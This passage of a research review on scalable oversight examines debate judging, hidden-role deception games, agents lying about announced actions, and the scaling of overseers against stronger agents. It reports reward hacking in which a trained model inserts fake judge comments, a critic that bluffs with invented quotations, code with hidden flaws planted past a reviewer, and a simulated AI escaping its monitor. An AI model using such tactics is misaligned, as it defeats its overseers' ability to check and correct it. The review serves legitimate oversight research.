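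The researchers then replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters. Debate's lead over consultancy on the programming problems shrank from 0.140 to 0.033. Debate's score hardly changed, from 0.833 to 0.837, but consultancy's rose from 0.692 to 0.805. The stronger judge could find most of the errors without a critic.

Even debate's original lead depended partly on the judge's instructions, which were to be suspicious of the proposer and to work through an example. These instructions led the smaller judge to reject correct solutions when it heard from only one side. With simpler instructions, consultancy improved and debate's lead fell to 0.073.

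The judges did as well after the critic's first message as after a full debate. Adding a second consultant with its own solution, instead of a critic, made no clear difference to the Qwen3.5-35B judge and made the Qwen3-4B judge worse.

### When one debater is stronger

In all these comparisons, the two debaters were copies of the same model. To see what a gap between them might do, suppose that the truth is worth 200 points, which matches the 76% accuracy of the model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment. If the stronger debater's extra skill counts equally on both sides, the Elo formula gives the judge these chances of picking the right answer:

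| Gap between the debaters | Stronger debater has the right answer | Stronger debater has the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% | 76% |
| 100 | 85% | 64% | 74% |
| 200 | 91% | 50% | 70% |
| 400 | 97% | 24% | 60% |

A modest gap does little harm on average if each debater is equally likely to have the right answer. But when the stronger debater has the wrong answer, a 200-point gap cancels the advantage its opponent gets from arguing for the right one.

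Two of the 2024 experiments included debates between unequal models. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament of 20 debaters and rated each one separately for arguing the right and the wrong answer. Debaters were more persuasive with the right answer, and the difference was larger for the stronger ones. Kenton and colleagues did the same with five debaters, from Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro, in 512 short debates. All five did better with the right answer, but this advantage didn't clearly grow with skill. When the judge could see the whole question, the debaters' ratings differed less, so a capability gap probably mattered less. Both tournaments served mainly to rate the debaters, so they don't directly test the predictions in the table.

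Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, used two leading models of naturally unequal ability as advisers. They took 620 expert-level questions on which the models disagreed and exactly one was right. The better adviser was right on about 65% of them and the other on 35%, a difference equivalent to about 105 Elo points. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B, answered only about 20% of the questions correctly on their own.

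When the advisers debated, the judges' average accuracy was 49.2%. Guessing at random between the two answers would have given 50%, and always trusting the better adviser would have given about 65%. When the judges read separate explanations from the two advisers without a debate, their accuracy was 57.0%. The poor result with debate can't be attributed to the gap between the advisers alone, because the questions were also very hard for the judges.

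Jiang and colleagues then let the advisers work together. Each tried to find exactly where they disagreed and could switch to the other's answer. The judges' accuracy rose to 62.1%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than with debate, while two stronger groups of judges were 3.7 and 2.8 points less accurate.

This format helped the weak judge largely because the advisers nearly always ended up agreeing, which left little to decide. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. The format therefore depends on the advisers being honest, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. If both advisers agreed on a false answer, the judge would almost certainly accept it.

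### People and models as judges

People and models may respond differently to the same debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments on little-known topics in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false general belief about the topic.

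Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The 507 judgments were spread over five conditions, so the debate figures were 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. The improvement was statistically significant, but the final accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

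Combining several people's verdicts after a debate helped more. When votes were weighted by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Confidence was informative, since people who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate together added nothing.

Results with the model judges were mixed. Carro and colleagues first tested the judges without any added beliefs, then told them to take the view of someone with a true or false belief about the topic.

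| Judge | No added belief, before and after debate | Assigned belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85%, 90% | 52%, 53% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93%, 96% | 53%, 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92%, 91% | 50%, 60% |
| GPT-4o | 86%, 85% | 54%, 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85%, 79% | 52%, 51% |

Without assigned beliefs, only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant. Three small open models became less accurate, and the worst, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72% to 48%. With assigned beliefs, the gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were significant.

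The paper's title slightly overstates the contrast, since debate helped some of the models. After reading a debate, the larger models were far more accurate than the people, mostly because they already knew the answers. The people gained more from debate because they had more to learn, but that doesn't make them better judges overall.

### Training debaters to convince a weaker judge

In these experiments, researchers used debate to answer questions, but it is intended for training models. A judge's verdicts can serve as rewards for a stronger model when no one has the correct answers. The model may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of improving its work, a problem called reward hacking.

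Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), tested this on mathematics problems. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

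Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its rewards kept rising. It learned to insert fake judge comments in its solutions, and by 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. The judge's own replies became shorter and more superficial.

In debate, the same model also played a critic, which earned a reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary AI feedback and training on correct answers. Debate raised peak accuracy only slightly, but avoiding the later decline is probably more valuable, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

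The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the model quickly learned to fool this judge. Adding a critic helped, and letting the model reply to the critic raised accuracy further, nearly to the level of an ordinary debate before the normal judge. The reply gave the normal judge no clear benefit, just as rebuttals gave none to the judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

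The reply may have helped because the critic learned to bluff. In front of the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the model of misreading the problem. When the model could answer, it also used aggressive tactics such as capital letters, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. More rounds don't help every weak judge. In Khan and colleagues' hidden-text debates, where the debaters had no such training, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell after two rounds.

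Equal ability also didn't guarantee an even contest. In early trials with no word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long arguments, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also stops the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. They think training with debate will teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

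### What explains the conflicting results

Differences between tasks explain the most obvious conflict. When the text is hidden from the judge, debaters can reveal decisive facts, so large gains are unsurprising. But this doesn't explain why debate also helped three of Elasky and colleagues' judges, which could see everything.

The judges' prior beliefs explain some of the difference between people and models. A model that is already right 93% of the time has little room to improve. Carro and colleagues assigned models beliefs that lowered their starting accuracy to roughly 50%, which allows a test of this explanation. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o then improved, as the explanation predicts, but the other three large models hardly changed. The test is imperfect because a model that keeps its assigned belief may just be following instructions. But prior knowledge also can't explain why Gemma 3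 4B got much worse, since it had plenty of room to improve.

Some judges seem to be too weak. Gemma 7B in 2024, and Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B in 2026, gained nothing from debate. This fits Suttle and Lillis's finding that small models often accept whatever argument they have just read. But the ability a judge needs is different from the ability to solve the problem. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles alone and benefited greatly from debate, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the programming problems and didn't benefit. A judge that can't find a puzzle's rule may still be able to check a critic's claim that a proposed rule contradicts one of the examples.

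Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. That would explain why debate did not help the smallest models as judges, or Claude Sonnet 4, which may be too close in ability to the debaters. But human judges did benefit, though their gap was presumably the largest. In Elasky and colleagues' experiment, debate's lead over consultancy was almost the same with an 8.5-point gap in problems solved as with a 50-point gap.

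The judge's training probably matters as well. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues suggested that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly. After Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 569 examples from debates between people, it judged about as accurately as Claude 2.1, a stronger model. It judged less accurately when they trained it to imitate people's written reasoning as well as their verdicts.

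Most of the results can be explained if debate helps only when a debater offers something the judge lacks and the judge is able and willing to check it. Verified quotations make both conditions easy to meet. Elasky and colleagues' transcripts show that a judge may fail to check even when it can. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict in consultancy, it had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of cases. With a critic added, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, so more checking might not have helped here. But a judge that rarely checks would probably also make poor use of a better critic.

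## Deceiving and detecting deception in hidden-role and repeated games

In a hidden-role game, a few players know one another's identities and pose as members of the majority, who know only their own roles. The majority don't know who is trying to deceive them, whereas a debate judge knows that one of the debaters is arguing for a wrong answer. Hidden-role games test both deceiving and detecting deception, and a capability gap may affect the two differently. Engels and colleagues use a version of Mafia as one of four games for studying oversight, because villagers looking for the mafia resemble an overseer looking for misconduct.

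### How the games work

Mafia and Werewolf are essentially the same game. At night, the werewolves secretly choose a villager to kill. By day, all the survivors talk and vote to expel someone. The villagers win if they expel every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they make up at least half of the survivors. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an early test of language models, used two werewolves and six villagers, including a seer, who could learn other players' roles, and a doctor, who could protect someone from attack.

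In Avalon, no players are eliminated. Players propose small teams for missions and vote on each proposal. The members of an approved team then secretly choose whether the mission succeeds, and a single Evil member can make it fail. Good wins after three successes and Evil after three failures. In the full game, a Good player called Merlin knows who is Evil but has to hide this knowledge, because Evil can still win at the end by correctly naming Merlin.

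### Why a raw win rate misleads

The two sides rarely have equal chances. Suppose werewolves win 70% of games between equally skilled players. A player of average skill who is a werewolf in three quarters of their games will win 60% of them, while an equally skilled player who is a werewolf in only a quarter will win 40%.

The rules strongly affect these chances. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) added a Jester, who wins by getting voted out. In 60 games with three language models, the Jester won 60% to 70% of the time, and the werewolves never won more than 20%.

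A player's win rate also depends on its teammates. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, tested this in a simplified Avalon with four Good players, two Evil ones and no Merlin. They built a player called GRAIL, which uses a language model to talk and a separate statistical model to estimate who is Evil. They started with a Good team that used a weaker method, ReCon, and replaced its players one at a time with GRAIL players. The team's average win rate was 20% with no GRAIL players, 23% with one, 43% with two, 65% with three and 68% with four. A test with only one GRAIL player would have shown little advantage over ReCon.

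Other players' errors can distort ratings too. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition with 944 agents from 76 teams, which included a six-player Mafia game. The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, which handles team games and tracks each rating's uncertainty. But a few agents made so many invalid moves that a high Mafia rating could come as much from surviving other agents' errors as from playing well.

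Separate ratings solve the problem of unequal roles. Each model gets a rating *D* for deceiving and a rating *V* for detecting, and the Elo formula becomes

deceivers' expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((V − D)/400))

If the rules favour the deceivers, all the *D* ratings are higher, but the differences between models in the same role still reflect skill. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* rated seven models separately for each role in Werewolf, with ten matches for each pair of models.

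Clocktower Radio tests models on a more complicated game, Blood on the Clocktower, using mirrored games in which the two models swap sides. Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro have almost the same overall rating, 1747 and 1743. But Kimi won 76% of its games as Good and 74% as Evil, while MiMo won 88% as Good and 58% as Evil. Kimi played 34 matches and MiMo 26, so chance could explain part of this difference. Still, a combined rating, like those that widely separated models in SOCIALGYM's hidden-role games, can't show whether a model is better at lying or at catching liars.

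### Werewolf in Kaggle Game Arena

Game Arena, run by the competition platform Kaggle with Google DeepMind, is a public site where AI models play one another. Werewolf became its first team game in February 2026 (Kaggle, *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves*, 2026). Models play both villagers and werewolves (Kelly, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, 2026), and the leaderboard gives each model an "Equilibrium Rating" instead of an Elo rating.

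Ratings of this kind generally treat the choice of a model as a move in a larger game. A program searches for an equilibrium mix of models, where no player could gain by switching models, and rates each model by how much it would gain or lose against that mix. Models in the mix rate about zero, and weaker ones rate below zero. Unlike Elo, this method can handle non-transitive results, and a model's rating doesn't rise when the site adds many copies of an opponent it beats.

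On 22 January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro and the lighter Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places and also led Game Arena's chess leaderboard. By 2 April, GPT-5.4 was first with a rating of 0.00078, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with −0.003776, according to Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). The top two were probably almost level, though the Elo formula can't convert these ratings into an expected score. All the leading companies have since released newer models, so the order has probably changed.

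The leaderboard suggests that capable models do well at Werewolf overall. Because it combines results from both roles, it doesn't show whether capability helps the werewolves or the villagers more.

### SocialGrid

*SocialGrid* (Shindo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for the two roles in a game modelled on the video game *Among Us*. Five crewmates move around a four-room building doing tasks, while two impostors try to kill them without being seen. From time to time, all the players vote, without discussion, on whom to expel. The crew wins by expelling both impostors or by finishing its tasks before time runs out.

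In each game, one model controlled the whole crew and another controlled both impostors. A program gave all the players directions so that getting lost wouldn't decide the result. The models played on two maps of different sizes.

| Model | Wins as crew, small map | Wins as impostors, small map | Wins as crew, large map | Wins as impostors, large map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.4% | 98.5% | 17.0% | 95.9% |
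| Qwen3-30B | 7.7% | 88.5% | 7.6% | 93.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 5.5% | 92.7% | 3.3% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5% | 97.6% | 5.2% | 91.1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning 14B | 2.6% | 86.2% | 6.5% | 93.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.1% | 93.3% | 1.1% | 93.3% |

Impostors won about 93% of games, which is equivalent to an advantage of about 440 Elo points for playing that role. Even the best model on the list usually lost when it played as crew against the worst impostors.

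Capability seems to have helped the crew somewhat more than the impostors. By the Elo formula, gpt-oss-120B's results as crew put it about 250 to 280 points ahead of the average of the other five models. Its large lead as impostor on the small map is partly due to its impostors never facing its own crew, the only one that won often. Against the remaining crews, the other models' impostors won about 94% of games on both maps, and gpt-oss-120B's impostors were ahead of them by roughly 240 points on the small map and 55 on the large one. These estimates are rough because each model played only about 80 games per role on each map.

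The crew's advantage doesn't seem to come from detecting impostors. On average, 29.9% of crew votes went to an impostor, compared with 33% for random voting at the start of a game. The best detector, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 32%. A separate analysis of 64,184 votes found an accuracy of 40%, but random voting would also be right 40% of the time after one crewmate had died, and 50% after two. The crew that won most often probably did so by finishing its tasks. In trials without impostors, gpt-oss-120B was the only model that completed every task when it had directions.

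Players based most votes on weak clues, such as someone moving erratically. They cited strong evidence, such as seeing a kill, for only about one vote in eight. The impostors never voted for each other.

Shindo and colleagues conclude that this kind of social reasoning doesn't improve with model size. Qwen3-30B did finish above both 70B models on each map, and Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, came third on the large map. But Qwen's lead over the 70B models on the small map was about two extra wins in 80 games. Size is also a poor measure of capability here, because the models come from different families and DeepSeek-R1 played with its step-by-step reasoning turned off.

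The game's settings may also favour the impostors. Shindo and colleagues acknowledge that a longer wait between kills might have helped the crew. The players couldn't talk, so the results don't measure lying in conversation, which is the main skill in Werewolf.

### Good and Evil teams in Avalon

Rahimirad and colleagues let players talk and had different models play each side. GRAIL and ReCon both used GPT-4.1 as their language model. The table shows how often the Good team won over 20 games per pairing.

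| Good team | Evil team: DeepSeek-R1 | Evil team: o4-mini | Evil team: ReCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 90% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 50% | 5% |
| ReCon | 50% | 25% | 15% |
| GRAIL | 70% | 90% | 45% |

In Avalon, DeepSeek-R1 did better than o4-mini in both roles. Replacing o4-mini with DeepSeek-R1 raised the win rate by 40 to 45 percentage points on the Good side and by 20 to 25 on the Evil side. Good also won more often when both sides used DeepSeek-R1 (70%) than when both used o4-mini (50%). This suggests the stronger player's extra skill was more useful for detecting deception than for deceiving. But the difference between 70% and 50% is only 14 wins against 10, which could easily be due to chance, and it isn't clear that DeepSeek-R1 is the more capable model outside Avalon.

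There is better evidence that detection requires a fairly capable model. Suppose two of the five players in a game of Avalon are Evil, and two missions fail, one with Alice and Bob and the other with Carol and Dave. Each mission must have included one Evil player, so Eve, the fifth player, must be Good. The 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 got this wrong, while larger models could solve it. Rahimirad and colleagues also found that the smaller versions performed much worse at Avalon.

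A specialised tool can make up for this. GRAIL matched or beat the much larger DeepSeek-R1 because it inferred roles with a statistical model trained on records of more than 100,000 human games. Playing only on the Good side, it won 67% of its games in a study with novice human players. Its advantage in contest skill owes little to general capability. ReCon shows something similar for deception. It was the hardest Evil team for every Good team to beat, even though it used GPT-4.1, which, unlike DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, isn't a reasoning model.

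### Reputation across games

In most of these experiments, every game starts afresh. But in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), copies of GPT-5.1 played 188 games of Avalon, and in most games they had notes on earlier ones. In one series, the same five named players played 50 games in a row. After each game, they learned everyone's role and wrote comments on one another.

Players developed reputations from these comments. They described Bob as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was Good and never after games in which he was Evil, though they knew his role by the time they commented. From game 21 onwards, the two players with the best reputations went on 46% more missions than the two with the worst. A good reputation could therefore help an Evil player join missions and sabotage them. Some players warned against trusting a pair just because it had been reliable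 before.

Ellawela also varied the model's reasoning effort, or how long it could think before acting, in 18 further games. Evil players can let early missions succeed to gain trust and then sabotage later ones. They did this in none of six games at low effort, five of six at medium and four of six at high. In 76 other five-player games at low effort, they did it 36% of the time, so zero in six was probably unusually low. Even so, more thinking seems to make this strategy more common.

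It isn't clear that the strategy won more games. When Good completed three missions, Evil correctly named Merlin in 67% of attempts at low effort, 75% at medium and 100% at high, with three or four attempts at each level. These figures imply that Evil won five of six games at low effort, five of six at medium and all six at high, so it had little room to improve. All the players in a game also had the same amount of time to think, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable deceiver would gain more than a more capable detector.

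### Whether models hide better than people

Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, compared models with people by giving transcripts of Mafia games to a separate detector, GPT-4-Turbo. They used 35 games between copies of GPT-4o and 28 earlier games between people recruited online. The detector read each transcript up to the end of a given day, without seeing anyone's role, and named two suspects. The table shows how often at least one suspect was in the mafia.

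| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31% (of 35) | 46% (of 28) |
| Day 2 | 51% (of 35) | 57% (of 28) |
| Day 3 | 69% (of 32) | 74% (of 23) |
| Day 4 | 78% (of 9) | 63% (of 8) |
| All days | 52% | 59% |
| Random guessing | 38% | 40% |

The detector did better than random guessing on both the human and the GPT-4o games, so what mafia players write gives some evidence of their role in both cases. It was less accurate on the GPT-4o games, and Kao and colleagues conclude that models deceive better than people. But the difference is small, and it reverses on day 4. On day 1, the detector succeeded 11 times out of 35 with GPT-4o and 13 times out of 28 with people, a difference that could be due to chance. Combining the days doesn't help much, because the same games are counted several times.

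The transcripts also differed greatly in length. A GPT-4o game averaged 269 messages of about 110 words each, or nearly 30,000 words in total, while a human game averaged about 430 words. The detector may have been worse at finding useful clues in such long transcripts, or it may process text by a related model differently from text by people.

The mafia may also look more skilful than it is because the detector relied partly on the other players' accusations and votes. If GPT-4o's innocent players are poor detectives, their accusations give the detector less useful evidence. The experiment can't separate good deception from poor detection. It doesn't measure the effect of a capability gap either, because it used only one model as a player and one as a detector. A better test would put people and models of different strengths in the same games, in both roles.

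### Announcements before a repeated game

Agents can also deceive without hidden roles, by promising one thing and doing another. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games from economics, for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, read all the announcements and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the one it had announced. The agents used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and each combination of models played 20 times.

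The largest differences between these models came in the diner's dilemma, in which five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth $10 to the person eating it and costs $8, while a cheap dish is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner's payoff is

payoff = value of own dish − total bill / 5

Each diner gains $3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches from cheap to expensive gets $5 more enjoyment and pays only $1.20 more, since the others cover the rest of the extra $6. Whatever the others order, choosing the expensive dish therefore leaves a diner $3.80 better off and costs each of the others $1.20.

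The table shows average payoffs per round. In the mixed groups, the single agent announced first.

| Group | Llama | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 | – |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | – | 2.62 |
| One Claude, four GPT | – | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Five Llama | 2.99 | – | – |
| Five GPT | – | 2.00 | – |
| Five Claude | – | – | 2.00 |

The payoffs in the first row would match the GPT agents always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31% of rounds. Among Claude agents, Llama must have ordered the cheap dish in about 52% of rounds. The gap was present from the first round through the tenth.

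Claude and GPT earned the same because both always ordered the expensive dish. At first, they usually announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, but by the fourth round they were announcing their orders truthfully. Nobody gained from the early lies because they didn't change what anyone ordered. The equal payoffs don't show that the two models are equally capable, since neither could earn more in a single round by ordering anything else.

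Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as non-binding. When the others announce the cheap dish but order expensive ones, Llama orders the cheap dish and subsidises their meals.

Some of the results fit this explanation poorly. Llama's orders matched GPT's announcements a little more often than GPT's orders matched Llama's (52% against 43%), as the explanation predicts. But Llama's orders matched Claude's announcements less often than Claude's orders matched Llama's (55% against 80%). Llama doesn't treat its own announcements as commitments either. In groups of five Llama agents, the agents nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one.

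### A capability gap or a difference in convention

Llama seems to lose to more capable models because it follows a different convention, which is to cooperate, rather than because it is less capable. Groups of five Llama agents earned more than groups of five GPT agents in all six games. In a fishing game where the lake collapses if the group catches too much, they averaged 2.05 against GPT's 1.12. Cooperating helps Llama when its partners also cooperate, but it loses money when they don't. A more capable model with the same habit would lose money to those partners too.

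The gap also depends on the type of game. With one Llama agent among four GPT agents, it was 1.55 per round in the diner's dilemma but only 0.23 in a game about contributing to a shared fund. In a game about choosing when to visit a crowded bar, Llama did better.

Capability may still explain why Llama didn't adapt. After each round, the agents saw what everyone had announced and ordered, and they rated how much they trusted one another. A better player would probably have stopped ordering the cheap dish after a few broken promises. The experiment can't show whether capability was the cause, because it didn't measure general capability and Llama differs from the other two models in many ways.

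One further result fits neither explanation. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, Llama earned 4.38 per round and GPT 1.53. To produce those payoffs, the GPT agents must have ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time, although they apparently never ordered it when playing with a single Llama agent. The result needs repeating, partly because some of the paper's other figures for two-agent minorities look as if the labels were swapped. In the bar game, for example, Llama agents made misleading announcements about 98% of the time when they were in the majority with one GPT agent. With two GPT agents, the figures are 93% for GPT and 43% for Llama.

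Shi and colleagues propose testing whether the gap persists when the agents get explicit instructions about what announcements mean. If Llama stopped losing once told that announcements weren't binding, differing conventions would explain the gap better than capability would. Pairing a small and a large model from the same family would test capability more directly, because they would be more likely to share conventions.

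## How often a weaker overseer catches a stronger agent

Unlike villagers in Mafia, an overseer usually knows which agent to watch, but not whether that agent is doing anything wrong. The agent may also be more capable than the overseer, as will normally be the case if people use AI models they already trust to supervise newer and stronger ones. In work presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025, Engels and colleagues estimate the overseer's chances from the size of the capability gap. They wanted a number because regulators already set numerical risk limits for other dangerous technologies. In the United States, for example, a nuclear reactor's risk of core damage must stay below one in 10,000 per year.

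### Two ratings and a three-phase curve

In each contest, one model oversees another, which tries to do something without being caught. Every model plays both roles and has a separate Elo rating for each. The overseer's chance of winning depends on the difference between its overseeing rating and its opponent's rating as the overseen agent, as with the separate ratings for werewolves and villagers.

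Engels and colleagues then compare both ratings with the model's general capability, *g*, for which they use its Arena rating. They expect skill at any contest to go through three phases as general capability grows. Below some threshold, *g₁*, a model can't really play, much as a toddler can't make legal chess moves, so a little more capability changes nothing. Above the threshold, skill rises in a straight line. At a higher level, *g₂*, the model already plays as well as the game allows, and skill stops rising. If *s₁* and *s₂* are the lowest and highest levels of skill, then

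contest skill = s₁, if g is at most g₁

contest skill = s₁ + α × (g − g₁), if g is between g₁ and g₂

contest skill = s₂, if g is at least g₂

The conversion slope α equals (s₂ − s₁) / (g₂ − g₁). Suppose the contest rating for some game stays at 800 until general capability reaches 1100, then rises steadily to 1200 at a general capability of 1300 and levels off. The slope is 400/200, or 2. Two models with general ratings of 1150 and 1250 then have contest ratings of 900 and 1100, and the stronger one should score 76%. Two models at 1350 and 1450 are also 100 points apart in general capability, but both have a contest rating of 1200, so each should score 50%.

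A set of models may cover only part of the curve. The researchers therefore tried a straight line, a line with a flat section at one end or the other, and the full three-phase shape. They kept the version with the lowest value of

AIC = 2 × (k − ln L)

where *k* is the number of adjustable values in the curve and *L* is the probability it gives to the observed results. A straight line has two adjustable values and the full curve has four. Each extra value has to make the results at least 2.7 times as probable to be worth including, which guards against fitting bends to noise.

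### Counting to 21

To see whether all three phases ever appear together, Engels and colleagues chose a game simple enough to solve. Two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying between one and four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by ending turns on 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, because these numbers are five apart and the opponent can never reach the next one in a single turn.

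The models wrote programs to play the game, and the researchers ran the programs against each other. Weak models often wrote programs that broke the rules, and their ratings were roughly the same regardless of their general capability. Ratings then rose with capability and levelled off among the strongest models, whose programs used the winning strategy. These models had higher ratings as first player than as second, as expected in a game the first player can always win.

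A few models with low Arena ratings didn't fit the curve for the first player, and Engels and colleagues suspect that those ratings don't reflect the models' ability. The results from this game support the three-phase shape, but the game has a perfect strategy that fits in a few lines of code. No such strategy is known for overseeing an AI system, so the upper flat section may start at a much higher level of ability there.

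### Four contests between overseer and agent

The main experiments used 15 models. The list in Engels and colleagues' own summary names 14 of them, from Llama 3.2 3B, with an Arena rating of 1103, to a version of GPT-4o with 1377. They played four contests:

| Contest | Overseer | Overseen agent | Overseer's slope | Agent's slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers | One mafia member | Steeper | Less steep |
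| Debate | Judge | Debaters | Rising | About flat |
| Code with hidden flaws | Reviewer | Programmer | Nearly flat | Steep |
| Simulated AI company | Monitor | The company's AI | Rising | About flat |

In Mafia, both roles improved roughly linearly with general capability, but villagers gained more from it than the mafia did. Results from SocialGrid and the Avalon experiments pointed the same way, though less clearly. The Mafia games used one model to play all five villagers and had no special roles such as a doctor. Engels and colleagues warn that adding a second mafia member or mixing models within a team could change the slopes.

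In debate, stronger judges were right more often, but making the debaters stronger had almost no effect on the judge's accuracy. The main result comes from 20 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Results were similar for questions about long stories and for logic puzzles, though the logic puzzle results were noisier. On a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy mostly stayed the same as either the judge or the debaters got stronger.

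The line for debaters is probably flat because of the setup. Each result belongs to one debater model and one judge, so the same model presumably argued both sides and its extra skill cancelled out. The result therefore doesn't measure the effect of a gap between two debaters. Stronger judges may also have known more of the TruthfulQA answers already, so the result only partly measures how well they judge arguments.

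The code contest used 225 difficult programming problems with working solutions. The agent had to alter a solution so that it still passed the original tests but gave a different output on an input the agent chose. The overseer then examined the code five times and decided by majority whether it contained a hidden flaw. If the agent failed to produce such code in five attempts, the overseer won without examining any code.

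Agents gained much more from general capability than overseers did, which is the opposite of the other three contests. Stronger agents won more often because they produced working code more often, not because they hid flaws better. When the altered code worked as required, a given overseer was no more likely to miss the flaw if a stronger model had written it. Some of the overseer's wins therefore came from the agent's programming failures, so the contest's win rates overstate how often overseers catch flaws. The rules also don't penalize overseers for flagging harmless code, which a real reviewer couldn't do freely.

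Overseers still had the advantage in this contest among the models tested. Even the strongest agents won only slightly more than half the time against the weakest overseers. If the steep slope continues, it is a reason for concern about later models. Most of the hidden flaws were easy for a person to see, and each program was a single file, whereas real software spans many.

The fourth contest was a written simulation of a company close to building a very capable AI. The AI tried to escape and a monitor tried to stop it. In each of five simulated months, both sides submitted five planned actions. A third model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, acted as narrator, deciding what happened, telling each side what it could observe, and judging at the end whether the AI had escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times, except that Claude 3.5 Haiku kept refusing to take part.

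Monitors improved steadily with general capability. The paper describes the escaping AI's performance as mostly flat, while the researchers' summary describes it as rising more slowly than the monitor's. The escaping AI may have gained less because all the models came up with similar kinds of plans. It escaped in a large share of games, but it only had to write a plan that a narrator accepted, which is very different from carrying one out.

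### What each slope does

The steeper the agent's slope, the more a capability gap hurts the overseer. If the slope is 0, an agent more capable than the overseer is no harder to oversee than one at the overseer's own level. The overseer's slope doesn't affect this comparison, because the overseer is the same in both cases.

If overseers and agents each gain 100 points of general capability, the gap between them stays the same, but the side with the steeper slope becomes more likely to win. That side is the overseer in Mafia, debate and the simulation, and the agent in the code contest. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage, has a steep slope and faces an agent with a shallow one. Of these four, debate comes closest.

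### A chain of overseers

An overseer doesn't have to face a much stronger agent in one jump. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that works, people trust the stronger model too, and it oversees the next. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step:

chance for the whole chain = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

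More steps mean smaller gaps, which make each step safer, but they also mean more steps that can fail. Engels and colleagues looked for the number of equal steps that gives the best result. The mathematics is simplest when both slopes are 1. Let Δ be the capability gap between the first overseer and the final agent. Let *b* be the agent's built-in advantage, meaning its lead in the contest over an overseer of equal general capability. With *n* steps, each gap is Δ/*n*, and the formula becomes

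chance for the whole chain = [1 + 10^((b + Δ/n)/400)]^(−n)

The table shows what this gives for a total gap of 400 points.

| Built-in advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, 200 points | 3.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| None | 9.1% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
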